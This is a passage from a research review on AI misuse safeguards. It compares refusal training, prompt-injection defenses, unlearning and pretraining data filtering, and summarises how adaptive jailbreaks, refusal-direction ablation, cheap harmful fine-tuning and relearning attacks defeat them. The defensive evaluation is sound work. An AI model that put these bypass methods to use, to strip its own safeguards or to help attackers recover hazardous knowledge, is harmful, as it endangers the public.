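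Noticing a failure helps only if there is time to act. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly appeared and made every safeguard useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, because attackers still had a lot to do after getting the model's help. A developer who could restrict access within one month would be in time, but not if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days.

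### A secret trick and a sturdier measure

In an example with invented numbers, a model attracts 1,000 weak attackers a year, 20 funded ones and 1 very strong one. Without a safeguard, each succeeds half the time. The model's developers can add a secret trick that cuts the weak attackers' success rate to 1 percent but doesn't affect the others, and that stops working once it leaks. Or they can add a measure that works even when attackers know all about it, which cuts the success rate to 5 percent for the weak attackers and 20 percent for the funded ones.

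| Attackers | Successes with no safeguard | With the secret trick, before a leak | With the secret trick, after a leak | With the sturdier measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 weak | 500 | 10 | 500 | 50 |
| 20 funded | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 very strong | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total expected | 510.5 | 20.5 | 510.5 | 54.5 |

In a test with weak attackers who didn't know about it, the trick would look better than the sturdier measure. But *S*(*b*) describes informed attackers, and the trick leaves their chance of success at 50 percent whatever their budget. Over a year, the trick does better than the sturdier measure only if it stays secret about 93 percent of the time, which means attackers can know about it for no more than 25 days.

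These totals count all successful attacks as equally harmful. Before any leak, the trick stops 40 more weak attackers than the sturdier measure but six fewer funded ones. If a successful funded attacker does more than about seven times as much damage as a successful weak one, the sturdier measure is better even if the trick never leaks.

Expected totals can also mislead when a single success would be catastrophic. The sturdier measure reduces the expected number of successes among the 20 funded attackers from 10 to 4, but the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 99 percent if their attempts are independent. Getting that chance below 10 percent would require reducing each attacker's chance of success to about half a percent.

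Neither safeguard affects the very strong attacker. If only that attacker can cause a catastrophe, the developers have prevented hundreds of smaller harms and left the risk of catastrophe at 50 percent. If weak attackers can cause one too, both safeguards still leave a catastrophe almost certain. The verdict therefore depends on who can cause a catastrophe, and the developers can't learn that by testing the safeguards.

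### A secret that really buys time

Some secrets are clearly worth keeping, even though the disclosure question seems to rule out the secret trick. CITP gives the example of a troopship crossing an ocean. Its commander can't encrypt the ship, so the only choice is to hide the route. That secret is hard to replace, but it only has to last until the ship arrives.

Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, uses the example of a pit hidden under leaves to explain when such secrets work. The first intruder may well fall in, but everyone who hears about it will walk around the pit. If the defender keeps filling in old pits and digging new ones in unpredictable places, a map from the last attack is useless, so every attack is like the first. The locations then work much like a key, since the defender can change them and could safely announce that there are pits.

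Swire also contrasts pits, which intruders discover by falling in, with hidden cameras, which they may pass without noticing. This suggests a similar difference between AI companies' filters and their monitoring. When a filter blocks a request immediately, the attacker learns that the wording failed and can try another. Quietly flagging the account for later review reveals much less, so secrecy about how monitoring works may help for longer than secrecy about how a filter works. Saltzer and Schroeder mention the related suggestion of planting fake flaws and watching who tries to use them.

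Swire's later paper, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, notes that secrecy is much less effective when attackers can probe a system repeatedly and with little effort, as they can with firewalls and mass-market software. The same applies to a public chatbot. Schneier accepts that secrecy may keep less capable terrorists from finding weaknesses, but points out that it also prevents citizens from judging whether the government's protections work.

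Secrecy is easiest to justify when it has an end date. Security researchers who find a flaw often tell the vendor privately and publish only after a delay, a practice that Hall and colleagues describe as coordinated disclosure. The delay gives the vendor time to make a repair that will still work after publication. The secret trick could be used the same way. If its developers kept it secret for one month while they built the sturdier measure, it would prevent about 41 successes that they couldn't otherwise have stopped. They should count that as a gain of one month and not plan on a second.

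### A sound measure that breeds false confidence

The opposite problem arises when a measure works as intended but makes people careless about everything else. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, could lead to false confidence in the whole system. Security requires preventing every unauthorized use, so blocking one route perfectly doesn't show that the others are blocked.

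They also saw why strong mechanisms can produce misleading numbers. A developer can calculate how long it takes to guess a password. But if systematic guessing can't beat a mechanism, an attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or look for a mistake in its implementation, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that takes. Smith adds that even when developers can estimate the work for two kinds of attack, they often can't compare the figures. Developers may be tempted to report the figure that is easy to calculate, which is usually for the attack a sensible opponent wouldn't choose.

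False confidence can increase harm in ways that *S*(*b*) for a single measure doesn't include. Suppose a filter cuts the harm from each use of a model by 80 percent, and its developer feels safe enough to allow ten times as many uses. If the new uses are as risky as the old ones, total harm doubles. Harm can also rise if the developer stops monitoring because the filter has a good record. A weaker filter might have led to less harm, because the developer would have relied on it less.

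The filter in the example still makes each use safer, so this isn't a reason to prefer weak filters. The mistake was expanding use because of the filter. A developer can guard against that by listing the attacks the filter doesn't address and estimating the risk for the whole deployment, including the extra uses, before approving them. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious estimates may raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. But a company that has just installed a very good filter is more likely to underestimate the risk, and should keep reading the transcripts.

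## Refusal training: does the gain survive an attacker who adapts?

Before developers train a language model to refuse, it answers most harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two small open-weight models, with and without safety training. The training reduced the rate of harmful answers from 69 to 0 percent for Llama-2-7B and from 85 to 2 percent for Gemma-7B. These tests didn't include any attempts to get around the refusals, and the gain shrinks a lot when an attacker tries to.

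### A refusal a few words deep

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Qi and colleagues found that safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens of an answer. The safety-trained Llama model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96 percent of the time. When the researchers put a refusal at the start of answers from models without safety training, the share of harmful answers fell to as little as 2 percent for Llama and 1 percent for Gemma. In ordinary text, someone who begins by declining seldom goes on to help, so a model can continue a refusal without having been taught to refuse.

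If *h* is a harmful answer and *h*₁ is its first token, then

*P*(*h*) = *P*(*h*₁) × *P*(rest of *h* | *h*₁)

Training can bring *P*(*h*) close to zero by making *h*₁ very unlikely, even if the second factor stays at 1. Ordinary training data does little to lower the second factor. People who write example answers don't start explaining a crime and then stop halfway, and a model that learns from its own answers is rarely penalized for continuing a harmful answer if it rarely starts one. But when an answer had already begun without a refusal, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to more than half.

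Shallow refusals are also easy to undo. Six small training updates on 100 harmful examples raised the Llama model's rate of harmful responses from 1.5 to 88 percent.

Refusals are shallow because of how developers have usually trained models, and developers can make them deeper. Qi and colleagues trained Llama on 256 examples of answers that start badly and then turn into refusals. In tests where the answer had already begun, the share of harmful answers fell from between 42 and 57 percent to between 3 and 5 percent. Against an automated search, it fell less, from 37 to 18 percent. The model did almost as well as before on a test of general helpfulness, but people who could retrain it on harmful examples could still remove its refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a newer method that suppresses unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard training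 and keeps doing so deep into the answer.

### What stays underneath

Refusal training leaves the ability to answer in place. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction (a pattern of internal activity) that largely controlled refusal. Suppressing it made the models comply with many harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Permanently removing the direction from a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 in computing, and the altered models did about as well as before on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

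Later research complicates this picture. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds that they have different directions with a shared core. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites evidence that recognizing harm and refusing are separate mechanisms, so a model can comply with a request it still registers as harmful. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that some signals for harmful content exist before safety training, which then seems to connect them to refusal.

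If that is right, a model gets its ability to answer and much of its ability to recognize harm from earlier training, and an attacker only has to break the connection between recognizing harm and refusing. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that these results come from selected models and don't show that safety as a whole is just a filter added at the end. Arditi and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to larger commercial models. Still, nobody has shown that refusal training removes dangerous knowledge, as unlearning aims to do.

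### Twelve defenses and an attacker who moves second

Researchers often test a proposed defense with static attacks, which are fixed in advance without regard to that defense. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how much this difference matters. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

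The researchers tested 12 published defenses, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. For each defense, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work from four kinds: gradient-based optimization, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search guided by a language model, and human effort. They gave the automated attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much computing that would take.

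| Kind of defense | Defenses | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training the model | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tested, and 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Secrets kept from the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case tested, and 95% |

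More than 500 people also took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. Automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time on a selected set of the same challenges, so a defense that survives an automated attack may still fail against people.

Of the three defenses that change the model itself, only Circuit Breakers was mainly meant to stop users from getting harmful answers, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign defend against prompt injection. The direct evidence about refusals is therefore narrower than the number 12 suggests, although all three failed in a similar way. Their developers trained them on examples of known attacks, and the protection did not extend to attacks designed specifically against them. Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers had seen the same with image classifiers, where only training that continually searches for new attacks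 had given meaningful robustness.

*Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk by Nicholas Carlini, one of the study's leaders, covers that earlier history. About ten years before the talk, researchers discovered that changes too small for people to notice could make a classifier label a cat as guacamole, and they went on to write more than 9,000 papers on the problem. Carlini describes a defense from a leading security conference whose classifier was 92 percent accurate on ordinary images. After he changed one character in the defense's test code, the classifier's accuracy under attack was 5 percent. Even the best defenses improved little in the four years after 2020.

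Carlini admits that defending image classifiers may have been too hard a problem, since the attacker had full access to the model. But he thinks defenses for language models are harder to evaluate. He can tell within two days whether a defense for an image classifier works, because there is a standard way to attack it and a clear definition of a mistake. Nobody has an equally reliable test for language models or a formula for harmful text. Defending text may turn out to be easier, he says, but researchers might not be able to tell when they had succeeded.

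### Why a fixed test measures obscurity

A static test uses attacks written by people who had never seen the defense. A good score therefore doesn't show whether the defense would stop an informed attacker or is only benefiting from obscurity. MetaSecAlign's developers reported that it blocked 98 percent of static attacks, but it blocked only 4 percent of adaptive ones, so almost all of its apparent protection depended on nobody having designed an attack for it.

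Adaptive attackers can know a defense's design and can learn from their failed attempts. The results for MELON, a defense that relies on an instruction hidden from the attacker, help separate these two advantages. Automated search succeeded 76 percent of the time with feedback alone and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge of the defense as well. Keeping the design secret helped a little, but most attacks still succeeded.

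*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at the ICML conference, measured the effect of feedback on stronger models. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which an AI agent does a job, such as reviewing a paper, while an attacking model controls part of what it reads. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees how the defender responded in earlier ones, while the defender starts fresh each round. In the first round, attacks succeeded 0 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and 1 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the fifteenth round, they had succeeded in 7.9 percent of contests against Claude, 9.5 percent against GPT and 16.8 percent against Gemini, and the rates were still rising.

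Those totals alone don't show whether the attacker learned anything, because more rounds also mean more chances to succeed. If every round had an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 rounds about 14 percent of the time. But in a separate experiment on three scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave two attackers the same number of attempts. The attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 contests, and the one that couldn't won none.

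When replayed, an attack that had beaten a model beat the same model again 67 percent of the time, but a different model only 12 percent of the time. This helps explain why defenses do well on old lists of attacks, which mostly come from other systems.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) repeats the comparison for newer prompt-injection defenses. It reports that defenses that let through few static attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, let through up to 50 percent of adaptive ones. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the adaptive tests used 40 cases picked for being vulnerable, while the static tests used all 420.

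### What adaptation does to current models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on refusals in commercial models. Franco used an attacking model to try to get three Anthropic models to answer 7,826 harmful requests. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies rated it harmful.

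| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

These models did very well compared with the 12 defenses. They also did almost perfectly against the fixed disguises, so a developer who tested only those would have underestimated an adaptive attacker's success by a factor of 50 or more. The searches were short, and most of the successful ones took only one or two steps.

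Whether 5 percent is a low rate depends on what the attacker needs. An attacker who needs an answer to only one of 20 similar requests would succeed about 64 percent of the time if the attempts were independent. An attacker who needs all ten steps of a difficult procedure would almost never succeed at that rate, and so would want a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's random search for universal jailbreaks found none for Fable 5.

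A newer model isn't always safer, so developers have reason to repeat adaptive tests for every release. Fable 5.1 was less robust than Fable 5 overall, though it did better on requests that endangered children. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1 and considers the size of the difference uncertain. Part of Fable 5's advantage under adaptive search came from how often it gave no answer. When it did answer, it gave harmful content about 10 percent of the time, the same as Opus 4.8. But the missing answers don't explain its much better resistance to persuasion.

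### Counting the attacker's computing

Carlini advises safety researchers to choose problems that don't require a model to resist every possible input. One more modest goal is to make attacks require a lot of computing. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored how much computing their attacks used, but Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure it in *Risk Under Pressure* by counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses. A model with *N* parameters needs about 2*NL* operations to process *L* tokens, so an 8-billion-parameter model uses about 4 trillion to write 250 tokens. Adding up the operations for all the attempts gives a curve of success against computing, which is a measured version of *S*(*b*). One summary of the curve is the average computing per request at which half of the harmful requests have succeeded.

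The researchers applied this to Tulu 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The middle two columns of the table give the computation needed for 50 percent success, in trillions of operations.

| Version of the model | Another model revises the request | Ready-made templates | Success of templates after ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
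| Before instruction and safety training | 11 | 9 | 100% |
| After imitating example answers | Never reached 50% | 52 | 50% |
| After learning from preferences | 80 | 41 | 67% |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 72 | 26 | 90% |

Training the model to imitate good answers, including refusals, made the template attack take almost six times as much effort. The later stages halved that effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the later training included too few attacks and rewarded abilities other than careful refusal. A developer who measured robustness after the second stage but released the model from the fourth would have overestimated the released model's robustness to this attack.

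Safety-specific training also gave mixed results. In a version of Qwen3-4B with this training, the compute needed to reach a 50 percent success rate rose from 31 to 45 trillion operations for attacks in which another model revises the request, and from 21 to 25 trillion for template attacks. But the success rate of gradient-based attacks rose from 36 percent on the original model to 67 percent. The compute needed also differed about fivefold between kinds of harm, so an average can hide a category that takes much less compute to attack.

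Even where the attacks needed more compute, they needed very little. Running either of the two least compute-intensive attacks on 200 requests took between half an hour and an hour on a single graphics processor, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. Multiplying so little compute by six won't discourage anyone who is prepared to try at all. These were small open-weight models and each attack had only ten tries, so the figures don't carry over to commercial systems. But the researchers didn't adapt the attacks to each model's defenses, and adapted attacks would probably have been more successful.

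### Models that reason about their rules

Refusal training may work better if it also teaches a model to reason about its safety rules. Deliberative alignment does this by training the model to reason about them in writing before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compares this method with ordinary instruction training on two small models, using an attacker that revises its requests over several turns. On a model with 1 billion parameters, the attacker succeeded 88 percent of the time after ordinary training and 68 percent after deliberative alignment. On one with 7 billion, the rates were 68 and 18 percent. On the larger model, at least, most of the improvement remained when the attacker adapted.

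Letting a model reason for longer can also help. At OpenAI, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that attacks on two of the company's reasoning models usually succeeded less often as the models used more compute to answer. In many cases the success rate approached zero, though there were important exceptions. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller open models, but longer reasoning made the models less robust when the attacker had access to it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when the model is already fairly robust, so it seems to supplement good training rather than replace it.

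Reasoning also gives attackers something new to influence, since a model's reasoning can lead it to comply. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) tried to make models commit to refusing before they start reasoning. They trained models so that a disguised harmful request produced nearly the same internal activity as the plain version. They compared this with training the models to produce the same written output for both versions, and then trained a separate attacker against each defended model.

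Without a defense, the attacker succeeded nearly every time on all five models in the study. Training on internal activity reduced the attacker's success rate to near zero on three of them. Training on outputs worked well against fixed attacks but much less reliably against the adaptive attacker. In one test, the researchers replaced the reasoning of a model trained on internal activity with text that argued for complying, and the model still tended to refuse.

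This is the best evidence here that refusal training can hold up against adaptation. The test was still weaker than the one Nasr and colleagues set, because the attackers were small models with a fixed amount of training and none were human. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell say neither method is completely secure. They also found that subtracting a single direction from the defended model's internal activity made it comply again, so the method gives little protection once an attacker can alter the model.

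### Casual users and determined attackers

Refusal training clearly works against someone who asks plainly or copies an old trick. It doesn't depend on secrecy, since plain requests for harmful help still fail even though everyone knows chatbots refuse them. It also adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model.

The main drawback of refusal training is that models sometimes refuse harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes this to the similarity between toxic requests and harmless ones that look toxic, so learning to refuse the first kind makes a model refuse the second more often. Trained models can also fail to refuse harmful requests whose purpose isn't obvious. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two safety-trained models always avoided harmful answers when the aim was explicit but were less reliable when they had to infer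 it from scattered pieces. These problems are reasons to train more carefully, but they hardly count against training models to refuse.

Refusal training does much less against a determined attacker. The attacker's success rate rises within a few attempts, and the attacks take little compute on the small models where researchers have measured this. The training leaves the knowledge in the model, so blocking one wording of a request leaves many others to try. The protection doesn't last long, because attacking models keep improving and a new release may resist attacks less well than the last. The developer also can't tell a successful attack from any other answer unless something else checks it.

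Adding a check that works independently of the refusal is more promising. If a model's internal state still indicates harm while the model complies, a separate check could use that signal after the refusal has failed. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the signal grows clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. Such a check might fail for different reasons than the refusal does, but developers would have to test this against an attacker trying to defeat both.

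For a model on a company's own servers, refusal training makes a determined attacker work harder, and the extra attempts give other safeguards more chances to detect the attack. Refusal training on an open-weight model stops people who use the model as released, but anyone with modest skill can remove the refusals for a few dollars. A developer who releases such a model should estimate the harm from determined attackers as if it had no refusal training.

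## Unlearning: is the dangerous knowledge gone or only hidden?

Refusal training leaves a model able to answer dangerous questions, so an attacker can always look for a way to get the answers. A model without the knowledge couldn't reveal it, however the attacker worded the request and even if they had removed its refusals. In the same way, the computer that stores only hashes can't reveal a password. Removing knowledge would therefore do much better on the target question than refusal training does.

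With unlearning, developers try to achieve this by changing a model that has already learned dangerous material. They can also keep that material out of the training data, or use an unlearned model to train a new one. These options differ greatly in cost, and in whether they remove the knowledge or only suppress it, leaving it in the model but harder to reach.

### How developers make a model forget

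A neural network doesn't keep its facts in separate files that a programmer could delete, so unlearning methods train the model further using two collections of text. The forget set covers the dangerous subject, and the retain set covers things the model should still know. After this training, the model should do badly on the forget set and about as well as before on the retain set.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe three main ways to do this. Gradient difference reverses ordinary training for the forget set. If *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, the method minimizes

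*L*(retain) − *L*(forget)

so the model scores better as its predictions about the dangerous subject get worse. Entropy maximization trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible next words when the subject comes up, which makes its answers uninformative. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activity. It pushes the activity that dangerous text produces toward a random direction while keeping the activity for harmless text close to what it was.

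All three methods reward a model for behaving as if it lacked the knowledge, whether training erased the knowledge or only blocked access to it.

### Why a low score proves little

Researchers often test unlearning with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of four-choice questions about knowledge related to dangerous work. Random guessing gets 25 percent right, but a score near 25 percent can't show whether a model never learned the answers or is suppressing them. The benchmark can also overstate what a model knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer got 46 percent of the biology questions right.

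Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let *Y* be the correct answer, θ the model's parameters after training and *U* the unlearning process. The process has removed the fact only if

*I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the correct answer had been 1949 instead of 1948, the parameters after unlearning should not be predictably different.

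An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows that a model can behave perfectly and still fall far short of this standard. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they retrained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialized network trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's parameters evidently still held much of its Korean, although this didn't show in its outputs.

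### The relearning test

Researchers can look for hidden knowledge by briefly retraining a model and checking whether the knowledge returns faster than the model could learn it from scratch. But if they retrain it on the forgotten facts, they may be teaching it those facts again. Deeb and Roger avoided this by retraining on 628 of the forgotten facts and testing on 157 others. One of their datasets consisted of the years of twentieth-century events. Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so a large improvement on the 157 must come from knowledge that was still in the model.

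They applied the test to Llama 3 8B after unlearning with RMU, gradient difference or training on wrong answers. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the unlearned versions recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This ratio doesn't correct for guessing, but most of the knowledge had survived even allowing for that. If the original model scored 65 percent, for example, an unlearned model with a ratio of 88 percent would score about 57 percent and keep about 80 percent of the original's advantage over chance.

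Deeb and Roger also checked the test itself. A model not trained on a set of randomly invented birthdays scored at most 31 percent after retraining on some of them, so the test added little knowledge. They then built a model that contained the birthdays but did not reveal them, scoring 35 percent. Retraining raised its score to 83 percent. A failure to recover knowledge would be less conclusive than a success, because each fact might be hidden in a different way.

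Unlearning worked better on birthdays that the researchers had added in a later round of training, where two of the three methods kept recovery below 35 percent. Benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then try to remove them may therefore make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from the original training.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared two unlearning methods with refusal training on Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model. They retrained each version on ten examples from the retain set, which by design contained none of the hazardous knowledge. The original model scored 64.4 percent on the WMDP biology questions.

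| Protection | Score with the protection | Score after ten harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| Negative preference optimization, another unlearning method | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% |

Ten examples of harmless text couldn't have taught the model this much hazardous biology. RMU, which Łucki and colleagues considered the most powerful unlearning method for hazardous knowledge, held up worse than refusal training in this test. RMU held up better when they tried to read answers directly from the model's internal activity. Those answers were correct 32 percent of the time with RMU and 48 percent with refusal training.

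People can also recover hidden knowledge just by talking to a model. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI asked experienced testers to hold conversations with models instead of sending single requests. The testers beat four defenses meant to block harmful answers on 52 to 88 percent of 240 requests. The researchers also ran six automated attacks on three of the defenses, and together these succeeded on 8 to 68 percent.

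The testers then tried to get answers to 43 biosecurity questions from a model that had undergone RMU. They recovered 51.2 percent of the answers, compared with 25.6 percent for the six automated attacks combined and 11.6 percent for the best single one. Like the adaptive tests of refusals, this shows how much a fixed set of attacks can miss. But the testers, who had no technical background in biosecurity, spent 240 hours, about 11 for each of the 22 answers they recovered. Suppression can therefore slow down someone who has only a chat window, but it hardly slows someone who can retrain the model.

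### Newer methods

These results date from 2024 and come from small models, but work from 2026 reaches similar conclusions. *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and finds current defenses largely unsuccessful. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that safeguards designed to resist retraining still leave harmful knowledge in the model, where attackers can reach it without retraining. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) also describes existing unlearning methods as vulnerable, and includes a test with only 75 retraining steps on a small part of the forgotten material.

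*BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that scored 0.97 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, compared with 0.83 for the next best. It still performed worse when the researchers retrained the model on the forgotten text. This is weaker evidence that the knowledge was only hidden than Deeb and Roger's test provides, because the retraining may have taught the facts again, but it shows that a high forgetting score is a poor guide to how long the forgetting will last.

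*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers one explanation for why retraining can undo unlearning. Most methods mainly change the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity, and retraining easily reverses those changes. Changes to weaker patterns largely survive, so the paper proposes a method that changes those patterns too. This might make suppression last longer, but the method would still have to pass a test that used other ways of finding hidden knowledge.

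### Keeping the knowledge out

If removing knowledge is so hard, developers could avoid teaching it. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used keywords to flag documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological threats. In the strictest version, they dropped every flagged document, about 8 percent of the total. In another, they used a small classifier to put some of the harmless flagged documents back in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

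The filtered models scored near chance on the harder form of the biology test and about as well as an unfiltered model on general knowledge. The researchers then retrained them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The models' scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's, whereas attackers could undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't undo the effects of filtering either, but it quickly undid Circuit Breakers, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. A company could therefore remove that kind of suppression by accident when adapting a model to its own documents.

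The ten thousand steps used 305 million tokens, only about 0.06 percent of the text used to train the models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that full recovery would take more retraining than they did, but a small group could afford even ten times that price.

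Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers at AISI, measured the cost directly in models that learn patterns in proteins. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with up to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the larger models clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. Most of the loss was in one family of viruses, though, and performance on some others hardly fell. Retraining the largest model on the missing proteins cost between $47 and $79 and restored its lost ability to model viral sequences. This retraining took less than half a percent of the computing used to train the model originally, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

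More precise filtering may make dangerous knowledge harder to restore. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because its models were too small to have dangerous abilities. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole documents removed, the equivalent figure was one thirtieth. Undoing the token filter took 13 times as much retraining text as undoing RMU.

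AI companies have reported more modest results or kept them secret. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic reduced a model's score on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, removing a third of its advantage over guessing. They left resistance to retraining for later work. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model. But Fortune (2025) quotes Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, as calling the companies "incredibly secretive" about such work, so outsiders can't easily judge how well it was done.

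### Rebuilding the model

Filtering means sorting the whole training collection and training a model from scratch, so it doesn't help a developer who has already trained one. Lee and colleagues instead start with unlearning that takes little compute, then train a new network to copy the unlearned model's outputs, a process called distillation. The new network learns the old one's behavior without its hidden knowledge, because that knowledge doesn't show in the outputs.

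They also tried a cheaper version that damages the old model's parameters instead of starting over:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβ*N*

Here θ is the unlearned model's parameters, *N* is random noise, β sets the noise's strength and α sets how much of θ to replace. They then train the damaged model to copy the unlearned one. A larger α destroys more hidden knowledge, but repairing the model then takes more computing. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted retraining about as well as a perfectly filtered model and took 60 to 80 percent as much computing.

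Distillation was less successful on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model from Google. It slowed relearning of hazardous knowledge but reduced the model's average score on a general knowledge test by nearly 5 percent. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the model too briefly, since they used only 0.015 percent as much text as Google's original training.

Developers who are still planning a training run can confine dangerous knowledge to one part of the network and delete that part later. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) did this with biology in a model trained on Wikipedia. When the model learned from a biology article, only a small reserved set of parameters changed. This also helps with articles that a classifier missed, because their contents tend to end up in the reserved parameters anyway. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues,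 2026) extended the idea to separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialized programming language. A company could turn on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else.

| Approach | Largest model | Resistance to retraining | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion parameters | Still below the unfiltered model after 305 million tokens | Under 1% of training computing |
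| Token filtering (Rathi and Radford) | 1.8 billion | 13 times as much text as RMU | A classifier costing a small fraction of training |
| Distillation with noise (Lee and colleagues) | 2 billion | Close to perfect filtering after 500 steps, in models of about 100 million parameters | 60–80% of retraining from scratch |
| Reserved parameters (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | 92 million tokens, against 13 million for RMU | 6% slower training |
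| Removable modules (Roland and colleagues) | 5 billion | About as good as filtering after 0.5 million tokens | One training run instead of five |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different models, subjects and definitions of recovery. The removable modules were tested against an especially weak attacker, and Roland and colleagues expect more retraining would bring back some of the knowledge. Still, the approaches that prevent learning or rebuild the model consistently did better than those that only adjust it afterward.

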